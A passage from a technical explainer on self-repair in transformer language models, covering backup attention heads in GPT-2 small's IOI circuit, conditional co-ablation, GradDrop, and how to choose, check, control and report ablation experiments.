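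Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that attempts to remove the interactions by changing the estimator or the unit of analysis all fail in predictable ways. For instance, treating heads A and B as a single unit gives the correct joint effect of 2.0 but no longer shows that A supplied all of it in the intact model.

An interaction between two components also doesn't prove that one reads the other's output, because a later component may respond to both. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to test this, since patching a whole component gives the same result whether it affects another component directly or through a third.

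### OR gates, noising and denoising

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* considers AND gates, which need all their inputs, OR gates, which need only one, and ADDER gates, where each input contributes separately.

The paper also distinguishes two kinds of intervention. Noising, which most circuit searches use, starts from a normal prompt and replaces activations with corrupted ones, usually from an altered prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores the original activations. In the table, an AND or OR gate contributes 1 when it works, and each input of an ADDER gate contributes 1.

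| Gate | Loss from corrupting one input | Loss from corrupting both | Interaction | Gain from restoring one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Noising one input at a time misses OR gates, and denoising one input at a time misses AND gates, so *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* runs both. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches must be equally strict. If one discards more connections than the other, some ADDER connections appear in only one circuit and get the wrong label.

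A noising search can miss some or all of an OR gate's connections, depending on its method. Gradient-based methods find none of them. A greedy search that leaves discarded connections corrupted can find some, just as discarding head A first made B matter. Methods that learn which connections to keep can also find some. But the smallest circuit that reproduces the intact model's output needs only one connection from each OR gate, so keeping the rest doesn't help a search for small, faithful circuits.

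Denoising can still miss a dormant backup. Both inputs to the OR gate in the table are active on the normal prompt, but head B outputs zero there because A is working. Restoring A's original output in a corrupted run adds 2.0 to the logit, while restoring B's adds nothing. B's contribution appears only if the model recomputes B's output after losing A.

### GradDrop

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure that make attribution patching, a common way of estimating patching effects from gradients, give important components low scores. Their improved method, AtP*, has a correction for each. One deals with saturated attention weights, and the other is GradDrop.

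GradDrop addresses cancellation between routes to the output. In a four-layer model, for example, a head in layer 1 might raise a logit by 1 directly, while layer 3 responds by lowering it by 1. The ordinary gradient adds the two effects, so the head scores 0. GradDrop runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution but not along the residual stream. Blocking layer 3 gives an estimate of 1, and blocking layer 2 or 4 gives 0. Blocking layer 1 also gives 0, because the head is in that layer. GradDrop adds the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one, so the head scores 1/3.

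This helps with a component such as head A, whose effect other components offset, but not with B, because all the backward passes use activations from the intact model, where A is still working. Blocking a gradient doesn't switch A off. Kramár and colleagues also give a way to bound the probability that AtP* has missed an important component, but they judge importance by activation patching, so a backup that has no effect when patched alone would not count as missed.

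### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues proposed a method for finding such backups in July 2026. Conditional co-ablation tests every candidate twice, with the known components in place and with them removed. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the set to remove (the three name movers) and the candidates (the other 141 heads).
2. Run the intact model on 96 prompts and record the logits at the last position.
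3. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
4. Ablate all three name movers together and record the new logits.
5. With the name movers still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and record the further change.
6. Subtract the size of the change in step 3 from the size of the change in step 5, and rank the candidates by the result.

The size of a change covers the whole vocabulary:

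size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact run, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Raising every logit equally therefore counts as no change, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the prompts need no labels.

Subtracting the size from step 3 filters out heads that matter all along. Without this subtraction, an S-inhibition head with a large effect both before and after the removal would rank above a backup whose effect grows from almost nothing to a modest size.

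Conditional co-ablation also measures the combined effect of all a candidate head's interactions with the name movers. This sum equals the change in the candidate's effect when the name movers are ablated. With three name movers, each candidate has seven interactions: three pairwise, three three-way and one four-way. The method obtains their sum for every candidate in the model from 283 ablation tests. Measuring only the pairwise interactions would take 567 tests and miss the three-way and four-way ones. Scoring all the heads takes about six seconds in GPT-2 small and six minutes in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

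The ranking can miss two kinds of response. Interactions with opposite signs may cancel in the sum. More importantly, the score compares the sizes of effects and ignores their direction, so it finds heads that take over but tends to miss heads that stop suppressing the answer. If a head's contribution changes from −0.5 to 0 logits, it has supplied 0.5 logits of repair, but ablating it has a smaller effect than it did before the removal, so the head falls towards the bottom of the list.

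### How much the other heads make up

Gong and colleagues measured the direct contributions of three groups of heads before and after ablating the name movers. The row for the rest of the model is the remainder.

| Source | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
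| Rest of the model | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
| Logit difference | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The model recovers about 89% of what the name movers supplied. The eight backups account for only half of the recovery, and the other 133 heads account for slightly more than half. Those 133 include the two negative name movers, which stop suppressing "Mary" when the name movers are ablated. A complete list of backups would therefore leave much of the compensation unexplained.

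The interaction between the two groups is large. When Gong and colleagues ablated heads one at a time, the losses added up to 0.30 for the three name movers and 0.37 for the eight backups. These single effects predict a loss of 0.67 for all eleven heads, but ablating them together caused a loss of 1.30. Ablating each group separately caused a loss of 0.28 for the name movers and 0.30 for the backups, so the remaining 0.72 is the interaction between the groups. For a random set of the same size, the effects were roughly additive.

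Even then, about half of the original logit difference remained. In the intact model, the eleven heads together had directly contributed 3.09 logits, more than the whole logit difference, so other components must still have been compensating after both groups were ablated.

The backups take over gradually. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps and measured how much ablating a backup lowered the logit difference at each step.

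| Strength removed from the name movers | Logit difference | Average loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 0.104 |

The last column rises almost linearly, so these heads respond gradually rather than switching on when the name movers fail. We would also expect this pattern if interactions grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations.

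### Why the loss was 11% and not 5%

The loss of 0.284 is about 11% of the intact logit difference, roughly twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues found for the same three heads.

Gong and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, whereas Wang and colleagues replaced them with averages over ABC prompts. Zero ablation also removes the constant part of the heads' output, which those averages preserve, so a larger loss is unsurprising.

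The prompts also differed. Gong and colleagues used one sentence template instead of 15, and their intact logit difference was about 2.57 instead of 3.56. A loss of 0.284 would be only 8% of 3.56, so the smaller starting value could explain about half of the gap between the percentages. The percentage also varies within the newer study, where the gradual-weakening experiment ends in a loss of about 9%. To isolate the effect of the replacement, a researcher would have to ablate the three heads both ways on the same prompts.

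The choice of replacement matters less for the ranking. Gong and colleagues repeated conditional co-ablation with mean ablation, resample ablation and random noise, and each identified the documented backups slightly better than zero ablation did. Their mean ablation averaged over IOI prompts and all token positions, so it doesn't reproduce the 2022 method.

### Recovering the documented backups

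Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. They compared the two states in the same way for three measures of importance: attribution patching, GradDrop and actual ablation.

| Measure | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Difference between the two |
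|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

All three measures do poorly in the intact model, better after the removal, and well when the researcher subtracts the intact score from the later one. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing two states of the model, and a gradient method can benefit almost as much as ablation. These figures come from the appendix to the paper's third version. The abstract gives 0.815 for the best attribution method in the intact model, which would make the advantage much smaller.

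Even with an AUC of 0.941, the top eight heads include only four of the eight documented backups, and the top 20 include six. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them raises the AUC to 0.984 and puts all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues prefer subtraction because division becomes unstable when a head has almost no effect in the intact model.

The list of eight also favours any method that removes the name movers, because Wang and colleagues compiled it by removing them. To check for this bias, Gong and colleagues drew up a second list without ablating anything. They looked for heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five heads they found were documented backups, and the other two were 11.1 and 11.6. Conditional co-ablation recovered this list with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single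 ablations.

This second list also shows that someone who knows what the primary heads do can find signs of the backups in the intact model. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" from the last position gives an AUC of 0.96 for the documented backups. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers across prompts gives 0.93. Both results are consistent with the proof, because these rankings use information about the primary heads, and GPT-2 small's backups aren't perfectly dormant.

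The second result is partly due to the backups' location, since all eight are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, the correlation with the name movers scores only 0.776, compared with 0.909 for conditional co-ablation.

### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

A high AUC shows agreement with a list. Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads compensate for the name movers, by ablating the name movers and freezing the top eight heads. Freezing these heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and an average of 0.27 for random heads.

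Freezing other sets of heads caused even larger losses. Freezing the eight heads GradDrop ranked highest lowered the logit difference by 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup, and freezing the eight heads most correlated with the name movers lowered it by 1.97. Freezing prevents every change in a head's output, whether the head would have taken over, stopped suppressing the answer or adapted in some other way. A large loss is therefore good evidence that the frozen heads' responses were helping, but it can't show that those heads are backups.

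Gong and colleagues therefore also ablated the selected heads together with the name movers, and compared the result with ablating the documented backups and name movers. On individual prompts, the logit difference differed from that of the documented ablation by 0.99 on average for the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation, and by 1.24 for random heads. An average error of 0.99 is large when the documented ablation lowers the logit difference by only 1.30, although they describe the match as close. The full next-token distributions matched better, with a divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads.

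They also added the selected heads to a circuit that had the name movers but no backups. The test measures the gap between how much the circuit loses and how much the full model loses when the name movers are removed. The third version's appendix also reports that this gap was 0.474 before the addition and 0.236 after it. Adding the documented backups left a gap of 0.300.

Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, reduced the gap more, to 0.181. But only one of the eight heads selected this way was a documented backup, and freezing all eight caused a loss of only 0.03 logits. So a circuit can come closer to the full model on this test by including heads that do little of the compensating. The starting gap is also uncertain, because the main text reports a gap of 0.75 falling to 0.21 for the same kind of test.

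### Other mechanisms and models

GPT-2 small's IOI circuit is the only circuit with a documented list of backups. For other mechanisms, Gong and colleagues compared their ranking of heads with a ranking by repair, which they measured by freezing each head after the removal. They used rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Heads removed | Rank correlation with measured repair |
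|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.030 |
| Average | 0.123 |

The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests, and the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.047 to 0.201, so the agreement is probably real, but it is weak even for the name movers. Conditional co-ablation ranks a few strong backups near the top, but its scores give little information about how much repair most heads supply.

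The evidence from larger models doesn't favour conditional co-ablation over methods that need less compute. In eight models from six families, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten further heads that each method selected. They measured the damage to the model's ability to continue repeated sequences, as a multiple of the damage when the ten further heads were chosen at random. Averaged over the families, the multiple was 6.70 for conditional co-ablation, 6.86 for GradDrop and 6.59 for attribution patching. One Qwen model raised these averages, with multiples above 22 for all three methods.

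Single ablations averaged 4.20, but in GPT-Neo-1.3B they identified a more damaging set of heads than conditional co-ablation did, with a multiple of 8.76 against 4.60. A method can score well on this test by selecting any heads that matter for the task, whether or not they were dormant. If the remaining induction heads were already active in the intact model, a method could find them without removing anything first.

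### Choosing the set to remove

Conditional co-ablation finds backups for a set of components that the researcher has already identified. Gong and colleagues treat identifying that set as a separate problem. Heads that write directly to the logits are the easiest to identify, because their direct effects are visible in the intact model.

Removing the wrong heads can make the ranking useless. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in average layer, damage when ablated, and size of the change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave an AUC of 0.688, and removing the induction heads gave 0.359. The low scores also show that the documented backups don't respond to just any damage of similar size.

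Leaving out some of the primary heads matters much less than including unrelated ones. Removing only one name mover gives an AUC of 0.94, and removing two gives 0.97. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74.

This limits how far a researcher can extend the search by repeating it. Also removing the highest-ranked heads and running the procedure again could in principle reveal backups that stay idle until the first backups are gone, and the researcher wouldn't need to measure the intact model again. But only four of the top eight heads in GPT-2 small are documented backups. If the other four are unrelated to the name movers, the second round would start with as many wrong heads as the set that scored 0.74.

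## Choosing, checking and reporting an ablation

A researcher must decide what to replace the ablated component's output with, which other components to let respond, and what to compare the result with. The right choices depend on the claim, so the researcher should settle the claim first.

### State the claim

Ablations can bear on at least three claims about a component, and compensation affects each one differently.

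| Claim | Experiment | Effect of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| It contributes directly to the answer | Calculate its direct effect in the intact run | None, although later components may already be cancelling the contribution |
| It is necessary | Ablate it and let everything else respond | Reduces the loss, and rightly so, because the question is whether the model can manage without it |
| It is sufficient, alone or with others | Ablate everything outside the set | Backups outside the set can't help, so the test doesn't reveal them |

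Most problems with ablation evidence come from testing one claim and reporting another. If a model does almost as well without a head, the head isn't necessary, but it may still supply much of the answer in the intact model.

Published work is often worded in a way that allows this mistake. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe activation patching as a measure of causal necessity and say that a negligible change marks a component as dispensable. That is fair for one component replaced on its own. But they use interpretability methods to decide which heads in a model should keep full attention and which can switch to a kind that needs less computation, and in some versions seven out of eight heads switch. Small effects from single heads can't show that so many heads are dispensable together. They also train the model further after the switch, which lets it adapt, so its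 final performance doesn't test that inference either.

### Check that the code ablates the right thing

An ablation can fail even without compensation. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small and found that it didn't isolate any head.

Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer produces 64 numbers. The model joins them into a list of 768, in which each head has its own block of 64. A matrix called the output projection then turns this list into the 768 numbers that the attention layer adds to the residual stream, and any of these can contain contributions from all 12 heads. The program used a hook, a function that intercepts values during the forward pass, to zero a block of 64 numbers after the projection. Because the two lists have the same length, the program ran without an error, but it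 removed a mixture of every head's output. The correct hook zeroes the head's block before the projection.

To see how much this matters, Huang ablated all 144 heads both ways on a copying task. Each prompt gives four words, then repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the five most important heads under each method did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap.

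Self-repair makes a bug like this easier to miss, because a researcher who sees small and erratic effects can attribute them to self-repair. Huang's code therefore checks before the experiment that the hook zeroes only the requested block of the projection's input, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

The researcher can also check the implementation by freezing every later component and the final normalisation while ablating the head. By the definition of direct effect, the logit should then change by exactly the change in the head's direct effect. Any difference beyond rounding error indicates a mistake in the hook or in the calculation of the direct effect.

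### Choose the replacement value

No replacement suits every claim. The last row of the table lists Li and Janson's method, which searches for the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

| Replacement | Reason to choose it | Main weakness | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Needs no other data and removes the whole output | Removes constants that later components rely on, and can shrink the residual stream | Mean ablation has a much smaller effect |
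| Mean | Keeps the constant part of the output | The average may not resemble any real output | The result depends on which prompts, or how many, go into the average |
| Resample | Uses an output the component really produces | Brings in information from another prompt | The result depends on the source prompt |
| Optimal constant | Fits a claim about necessity | Needs a search for every component | The constant does much worse on new prompts |

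The dataset used to compute the mean in a mean ablation can change a circuit's measured faithfulness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* finds that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rises steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the average, so two researchers who average over different numbers of prompts could score the same circuit differently. Resampling from the ABC prompts gave lower faithfulness than averaging over them, but the difference was statistically significant only when the ablation removed whole components rather than connections.

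Causal scrubbing is a stricter standard than mean ablation. It requires that a component described as irrelevant can take any value it has on the training data without affecting performance. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this standard was much harder to satisfy. The paper uses mean ablation anyway and argues that the loss of rigour is tolerable, but acknowledges earlier objections that mean ablation can push the model outside its normal range and remove variation the model depends on. Passing a mean-ablation test is therefore weaker evidence than passing causal scrubbing that everything outside a circuit is irrelevant.

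The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always change the conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, ablated each circuit with zeros and, separately, with means, and measured the drop in accuracy on every task. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuit.

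These correlations show that both methods agree on which ablations do more damage, but the methods can still differ on how much. The correlations also come from removing whole circuits, often dozens of components at once. A single head whose loss the model mostly repairs is a harder case, so it is worth running two replacements on the same prompts to see whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

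### Decide what may respond

For heads A and B from the first example, ablating A has an effect of 0.4 if B can respond and 2.0 if the researcher holds B at its original output. Both figures are correct, so a report has to specify which components were free to respond.

Leaving everything free gives the total effect, which is what a claim about necessity needs. To find out where the compensation comes from, the researcher can repeat the ablation with part of the model frozen:

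- **The normalisation divisors.** This removes repair by rescaling, which matters most for late heads and for experiments that track a single logit. If the loss grows noticeably, rescaling was hiding part of it.
- **Suspected compensators.** If the loss grows when they can't respond, their responses were helping. If it doesn't, another component may have stepped in.
- **Everything except one path.** This is path patching, which tests whether one component affects the output through a particular later one.

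In the version of path patching that Tan and colleagues describe, only the signal from the earlier head to the later one comes from an altered prompt. A null result rules out only that path, and the earlier head may still act through others.

Rushing and Nanda recommend path patching, freezing normalisation or avoiding zero ablation to keep the model closer to its normal state. They are concerned that ablations can create internal activations that no input would produce and that the model never learned to handle.

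Freezing has a similar problem. If a researcher removes the name movers in GPT-2 small but holds the negative name movers at their original outputs, the negative heads keep suppressing "Mary" at full strength even though little is left to suppress. The loss then reflects everything the name movers wrote, including the part that the negative heads normally cancel. This loss is a reasonable estimate of the name movers' direct contribution, but it exaggerates how much the model depends on them.

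### Measure and report both effects

Accuracy can stay the same even when an ablation has a large effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right, but the average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. That probability could fall a long way before another word became more likely. Huang also used an addition task on which the model scored 0%, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Huang chose and tested heads using log-probability, which could still fall on both tasks.

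Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploration, when the researcher wants to give components partial credit. They accept accuracy for confirming a result, since whether the model answers correctly is often what we ultimately care about. Continuous metrics can also disagree with each other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that patching MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts made the last subject token look more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. Choosing the metric in advance prevents a researcher from picking whichever one supports the hypothesis.

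Log-probability isn't a sum of the components' contributions, however, so measuring self-repair still requires a logit or a logit difference.

A useful report gives the ablated component's direct effect before and after the ablation, along with the change in the final output, in the same units and on the same prompts, so that readers can calculate the self-repair. If the direct and total effects are both small, the component could be irrelevant, it could be a dormant backup, or it could act through later components that a backup compensates for. A useful report also gives the spread across prompts, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

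### Ablate groups together

Single ablations can miss components that do the same job, so a researcher should also ablate suspected groups together. Candidates include heads that attend to the same tokens, later components whose direct effects change after the first ablation, and heads that conditional co-ablation ranks highly. The researcher should report the loss from ablating the group together beside the sum of the losses from ablating each component alone, so readers can see the interaction.

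How a researcher chooses the group can also produce a null result. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani ablated 256 learned features that were important on at least half of their IOI prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they ablated each prompt's most important features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by between 12 and 20. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

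### Compare with matched controls

Removing enough of any model will damage it, so a drop in performance is hard to interpret without a comparison. Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured them on the other. Their average effect on the second half was 0.412 in log-probability, which corresponds to cutting the correct word's probability by about a third. Measuring on the held-out half guards against choosing heads that looked important by chance.

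Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose effects averaged 0.029, and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, whose effects averaged 0.051. Huang needed the second control because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where damage may spread widely. None of the 2,000 sets matched the effect of the chosen five. The reported p-value of 0.001 is the lowest that 1,000 draws can give, because the formula adds one to both the number of matches and the number of draws.

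These controls took little compute because Huang ablated every head separately and averaged the effects, so each random set reused five of the 144 measurements. But separate ablations can't show whether the five heads compensate for one another. The controls for a joint ablation have to be joint ablations too, and each random set then needs new runs of the model.

Controls of this kind show that heads matter more than most, but not that they are specific to the task. To test specificity, Huang subtracted the heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, and about 8% of random sets gave a difference at least as large. With 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. Huang therefore claims only that the heads affect copying, not that they are specialised for it. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads did pass the specificity test.

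Li and Subramani found the same problem with whole circuits. As a control, they ablated random components from outside the circuit, matching its number of heads and MLP layers. For circuits found with one search method, ablating the circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating the control did, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. But ablating a different task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits overlapped heavily, and in one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP layers. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more task-specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but few of their neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

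A search for backups also needs the control that Gong and colleagues used, which is to remove other heads that do similar damage.

### How much does self-repair harm circuit discovery?

Rushing and Nanda defend circuit discovery by arguing that partial repair rarely changes which components a search selects, because a few components matter far more than the rest. Suppose two heads contribute 3.0 and 1.5 logits and no other head contributes more than 0.05. If the model repairs 70% of each loss, the measured effects of ablating the two important heads fall to 0.9 and 0.45, and any cut-off between 0.05 and 0.45 still selects those two.

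They qualify this argument. Repair can be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts or with some methods. If the model repairs some components much more than others, borderline ones can also fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. For example, a head that contributes 0.5 and gets 80% repair scores 0.10, while one that contributes 0.4 and gets 20% repair scores 0.32.

The first condition is the more serious one, because researchers usually look for circuits on narrow sets of prompts. On the IOI task, for example, much of the heavy tail disappears. Gong and colleagues found that in the intact model, the three name movers directly contributed an average of 0.84 each and the eight backups 0.07 each, a ratio of about twelve to one. When they ablated heads one at a time, the average loss was 0.10 for the name movers and 0.05 for the backups, or about two to one. The ratios aren't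 strictly comparable, because ablating a head also removes its effects through later heads. Still, a cut-off could easily separate the two groups by direct effect, but the gap between their ablation scores leaves very little room for one.

Near-complete repair can hide even a strong contributor. Rushing and Nanda suspect this kind of repair in heads such as 20.14 in Pythia-410M. Reporting the direct effect as well would reveal the contribution of a head that writes directly to the logits, but not of one that works through later components.

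The defence does not cover dormant backups, because a component with no effect in the intact model ranks at the bottom however heavy the tail is.

The defence therefore works best for finding the largest contributors on varied text. It is much weaker for narrow tasks in which several heads share one function.

### One null result, step by step

Suppose a researcher zeroes head H, finds that accuracy on a task stays at 98%, and wants to report that H plays no part in the task. The numbers in this example are invented.

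Accuracy is close to its ceiling, so the researcher switches to the logit difference. Ablating H lowers it only from 4.00 to 3.97. In the intact run, however, H has a direct effect of 0.90. Ablating H with all later components and the normalisation frozen lowers the logit difference by exactly 0.90, so the hook is working. The original sentence is therefore wrong. H does contribute to the answer, but when it is ablated, changes in the later components and the normalisation offset 0.87 of the 0.90 loss.

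Mean ablation leaves H with a direct effect of 0.10 and lowers the logit difference by 0.05, so the model repairs 0.75 of the 0.80 removed. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on using zero ablation. Freezing only the normalisation while zeroing H increases the drop in logit difference from 0.03 to 0.10, so rescaling accounts for a small part of the repair.

On half of the prompts, the researcher then looks for later heads whose direct effects rise after the ablation, and finds two, K and L. On the other half, ablating K alone causes a drop of 0.02, and ablating L alone causes a drop of 0.03. Ablating H, K and L together causes a drop of 0.85, while the drops from ablating each of the three alone add up to 0.08. As a control, the researcher ablates H together with each of 1,000 random pairs of heads from the same layers as K and L, and 95% of these ablations cause a drop of less than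 0.12.

| Evidence | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Accuracy doesn't change | Zeroing H alone doesn't noticeably affect how often the model is right on these prompts |
| The logit difference falls by 0.03 | The model hardly needs H while everything else can respond |
| H's direct effect is 0.90 | H contributes to the answer in the intact model, and other changes offset most of its loss |
| The joint ablation costs far more than the sum and the controls | K and L matter much more once H is gone |

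None of this shows that H is specialised for the task or that K and L exist to back it up. Showing that H is specialised would require a comparison with other tasks.

If H's direct effect had been zero, the researcher would have needed path patching to check whether H acts through later heads, and joint ablations with the heads known to produce the answer to check whether H is a backup. If those also found nothing, the researcher could report that H had no detectable effect on these prompts, alone or with the groups tested. The researcher still couldn't conclude that H is irrelevant, because H could be a backup that activates only when the model loses a combination of heads that nobody has tested.

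## What self-repair shows about redundancy in trained networks

A network is redundant if another part can supply what an ablated part supplied. An ablation can do little damage for other reasons, though a small effect is often taken as evidence of redundancy. Even when a network clearly compensates for an ablation, it doesn't always use a backup component.

### Four reasons an ablation can look harmless

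Suppose component A supports the correct answer, and the model still gives that answer after a researcher ablates A. There are four common reasons:

- Another component does the same work at the same time.
- Another component takes over once A is gone.
- A later component had been cancelling most of A's contribution and now stops.
- The residual stream shrinks, so normalisation enlarges whatever is left in it.

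The invented numbers below show the first three. A adds 1.0 to the logit difference, and X is the other component. A negative loss means the logit difference rises.

| Role of X | X before | X after ablating A | Loss from ablating A | Loss from ablating X | Loss from ablating both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same work at once | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Takeover | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
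| Released suppression | −0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the first row nothing compensates, and the logit difference falls by A's full contribution. The ablation looks harmless only if the researcher measures accuracy and X keeps the correct answer ahead. The other two rows have the same interaction term, so a positive interaction doesn't prove redundancy. They differ in the effect of ablating X once A is gone. The logit difference falls by a further 0.9 in the takeover row and doesn't fall any further in the suppression row.

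Only the first two rows are redundancy. A suppressing component never supplied the answer, and rescaling only enlarges what other components have already written.

All four can occur in one experiment. In GPT-2 small, the three name movers copy "Mary" in parallel, and ablating them activates backup heads, reduces the suppression of "Mary" and can change the normalisation divisor.

The names of the heads don't always match these categories. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream and don't receive each other's output. Two of the eight documented backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are in layer 9, while the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. Ablating the name movers therefore can't change what 9.0 and 9.7 write. If their effect on the answer grows, later layers or the normalisation must be processing the same output differently. Head 9.0 also behaves much like a name mover in the intact model,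 so it fits the first category better than the second.

Michel, Levy and Neubig found in 2019 that single attention heads are easy to remove, and Rushing and Nanda connect this finding with self-repair. It is compatible with any of the four explanations, and also with the heads doing nothing useful.

### Why would training produce a spare part?

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve the intact model's predictions. If a backup never affected the output on any training text, the gradient for its output would always be zero, and training could not build or preserve its ability to take over. A working backup must therefore have been useful at some point in training, or its ability to take over must be a side effect of something else that was useful.

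Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup behaviour. It would make backups useful, because a second source of the same information lowers the training loss whenever dropout switches off the first.

The Hydra effect appeared in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. This is weaker evidence that takeover can occur without dropout, because much of the compensation came from MLP layers suppressing less, which can be explained without dropout. Dropout could still increase takeover in models that use it. Testing that would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

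A related experiment suggests that transformers can tolerate damaged inputs without being trained on them, and that such training can increase this tolerance. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers with no MLP layers to continue clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When they then corrupted some of the numbers, the models still predicted the next number correctly at least half the time until about 40% of the positions were corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, that limit rose to 90%.

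The recovery did not seem to depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. Ablating four, six or all eight heads in a single layer left accuracy close to its previous level, although this is an average over layers, and one layer could still matter a great deal. Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted inputs as a separate problem from self-repair. One difference is that the sequences are redundant. A few surviving terms are enough to work out that a sequence rises by two, so the model can recover without a spare copy of any component.

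### The iterative inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and many components act to reduce its remaining error. The hypothesis draws on earlier work on residual networks and on evidence that language models build up the correct token over many layers. A model can still be fairly accurate after losing its final layer.

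Under this hypothesis, when a model copies a name, an early component writes a signal that a name is needed. Several later heads can copy one, and the first to read the signal does so. That head probably also writes a signal that the name has been copied, which keeps the others inactive. If a researcher ablates that head, the first signal is still in the residual stream but the second is missing, so a later head copies the name.

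This would explain why training maintains the later heads. The earlier heads don't complete the task on some ordinary text, so the later heads are useful during training, not only after an ablation.

The first piece of evidence is that some heads have a smaller direct effect when their own output is already present. Rushing and Nanda saved a head's output, then ran the model again and added that output to the residual stream that the head reads. For head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium, this lowered the head's direct effect, and the reduction grew in proportion as they added one, three and five times the output. They call such heads self-repressing.

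Other heads were self-reinforcing (their direct effect rose), and some showed a mixture of both. The hypothesis does not obviously explain why a head would contribute more when its task already appears to be done. Adding several times a head's output also disturbs the model a lot, because it changes the normalisation of everything the head reads. Even a clear case such as 21.1 shows a head responding to its own output, whereas takeover requires a later head to respond to an earlier one.

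Earlier results on that response are mixed. In GPT-2 small, unidentified information in the name movers' output holds back most backup heads, and this information could be a completion signal. But when Gupta and colleagues hid the name-retrieving heads' output from the backup heads in Pythia models, the backups didn't take over, as they should have if such a signal were all that restrained them.

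Rushing and Nanda observed backup name movers copying names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. They don't report how often this happens, but any such case undermines the idea that these heads exist only as spares. The observation also supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion that the redundancy partly reflects the narrow set of prompts they used.

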